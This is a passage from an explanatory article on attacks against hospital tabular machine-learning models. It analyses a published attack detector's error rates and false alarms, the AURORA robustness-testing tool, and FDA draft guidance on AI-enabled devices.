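One rule from the experiments signals an attack if the surrogate's uncertainty is below 0.23 and fewer than 35% of the record's neighbours belong to the class predicted by the hospital's model. Uncertainty runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for even odds. For example, if the surrogate gives a patient a 97% chance of diabetes, its uncertainty is 0.19. If 80% of the neighbours have diabetes but the hospital's model predicts "no diabetes", only 20% of them belong to the predicted class, so the rule flags the record. Unlike the similarity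 scores for FIMBA, this comparison doesn't depend on the order of the columns.

Wawrowski and colleagues tested the detector on 22 tabular datasets, four types of model and seven kinds of alteration, including random noise. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacked batches that the detector catches and the share of clean batches that it passes. In ordinary cross-validation, the XGBoost version scored 0.94 and missed 4% of the attacked batches. It must therefore have raised false alarms on about 8% of the clean batches, since (0.96 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.94.

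The detector also scored 0.97 on attacks it had not been trained on. However, precision in that test was exactly 1.00 and balanced accuracy equalled the share of attacks caught, as would happen if the test contained no clean batches. In that case, the 0.97 would not measure false alarms.

The method's reliance on true diagnoses limits its use in a hospital. Its most informative input was the monitored model's balanced accuracy, which can't be calculated without them. Without that input, the detector scored from 0.86 to 0.97, but some of the other measurements also use the true class of the record being examined. In this form, the detector is better suited to auditing past records than to catching false ones as they arrive.

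It also evaluates batches instead of single patients. If an attacker alters one record in a batch of 1,000 and that record's agreement with its neighbours falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the batch average falls by only 0.0008.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a different design for network traffic, with three models that each use a separate group of features: those an attacker can edit directly, those that depend on the editable ones, and those the attacker can't alter. A hospital could divide its columns the same way, for instance into typed entries, calculated values and fixed attributes.

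### An attacker who knows about the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector D with an alarm threshold t will look for a record that satisfies two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) < t

An attack can include evading the detector as a constraint, for example by adding a penalty when the detector's score is too high. A test that uses only ordinary attacks measures how often the detector catches attackers who aren't trying to avoid it.

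An attacker with a copy of a good detector can defeat it simply by trying repeatedly. If the detector catches 96% of altered records and each attempt has an independent 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Attempts on one patient's record would not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Limiting queries helps only if the attacker has to practise on the hospital's own system.

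Wawrowski and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked, but they acknowledge that such an attacker could craft changes that keep a record consistent with its neighbours. They recommend combining several different detectors, retraining them regularly and keeping the system's technical details private. Secrecy may delay an attacker, but their method and code are public, so a hospital that used them unchanged could keep little secret.

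Research on attacks has the same gap. Of the 53 papers in the review, only 19 tested their attack against any defence, and 15 of those tried just one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector for single records has the error rates calculated above, so that it catches 96% of altered records and wrongly flags 8% of genuine ones. The share of its alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If p is the share of records that somebody has altered, then

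share of alarms that are real = 0.96p / (0.96p + 0.08(1 − p))

For 100,000 records, the numbers are:

| Altered records | Altered records caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48,000 | 4,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 960 | 7,920 | 11% |
| 100 | 96 | 7,992 | 1.2% |
| 10 | about 10 | 7,999 | 0.1% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.94 in every row. Precision was 0.98 in the published cross-validation, but attacked batches must have outnumbered clean ones in that test, probably by about four to one, which no hospital would expect.

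If 100 records were altered, staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 270 hours to find 96 of them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8% to about 0.1%, and a threshold strict enough to achieve this would also miss more attacks. A hospital can instead have software compare every flagged record with the laboratory's original, so that 8,000 false alarms create very little work.

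False alarms are more manageable if the detector judges batches, as the published one does. A hospital that checked one clean batch a day would get a false alarm about every 12 or 13 days.

### Testing a model before use

A hospital can also attack its own model before relying on it. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, introduce AURORA, a free tool that runs several attacks and summarises the results in a score from 0 to 100:

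score = 100 − (targeted success rate + share of predictions changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

All three quantities are percentages. The tool reduces the first two when the altered records are implausibly far from the originals. If T is the largest plausible distance and e is the distance beyond T, it multiplies both rates by

1 if the record is within T

1 − 0.9e/T if e is between 0 and T

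T / (20 × (e − T/2)) if e is larger than T

In the case study, a model classified 1,000 records of network traffic from four features, two of them categorical. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Its typical distance was 147.22 and T was 4.03, so the multiplier is about 0.0014, which lowers the rate from 81.8% to an adjusted 0.12%.

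A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, was far more worrying. It keeps numbers within intervals based on the data and swaps categories in valid combinations. It reduced the model's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3% in 0.17 seconds and needed no adjustment for distance.

AURORA gives an average score across all the attacks and a worst-case score. With attacks that respected the table's format, the average score was 65, which the tool labels "robust", and the worst-case score was 13, which it labels "not robust". The worst case comes from A2PM, whose three percentages were 84.5, 89.2 and 88.6.

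The average score is a poor guide to safety because attacks that never work raise it. ZOO changed no predictions in this test, and leaving it out would lower the average to about 54 even though the model would be the same. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst case is the relevant figure for a diagnostic model.

The penalty can also mislead. When Silva and colleagues used only the image attacks in their original form, the scores rose to 83 and 73. The penalty had correctly discounted the impossible records, but almost no valid attacks remained, so the tool reported a lack of evidence as robustness. Silva and colleagues warn users about this.

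A clinical user would also need to check the threshold, T. AURORA sets T to twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute values of the numerical features' medians. In a table of 20 laboratory values that each run from 0 to 1 with a median of 0.4, T would be 8. But the greatest possible straight-line distance between two records in that table is √20, or about 4.5, so the penalty would never apply. AURORA also doesn't yet check relations between features, so a record whose lowest heart rate exceeds its highest could count as valid.

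### What regulators ask for

The most relevant official document in the United States is still a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in January 2025 and labels it nonbinding and not for implementation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

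The FDA's draft guidance covers cybersecurity as well as accuracy. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats the draft names, and according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, the draft also covers evasion. A manufacturer that followed the draft would therefore have to consider altered inputs, but it doesn't legally require a test such as AURORA's.

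Other rules already apply to many devices. Manufacturers of devices that meet the legal definition of a "cyber device" must address a set of security objectives, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The law firm also reports that the FDA now asks many more cybersecurity questions about AI devices. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the final version of its general guidance, recommends what manufacturers should document before a device goes on sale.

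Some of the draft's advice on data would also improve robustness tests. It recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, because a misleading pattern that occurs in both is very hard to spot. Testing at a new site would help show whether the cancer classifiers that FIMBA attacked had learned differences between laboratories. The draft also asks manufacturers to describe how they protect data from human error during collection.
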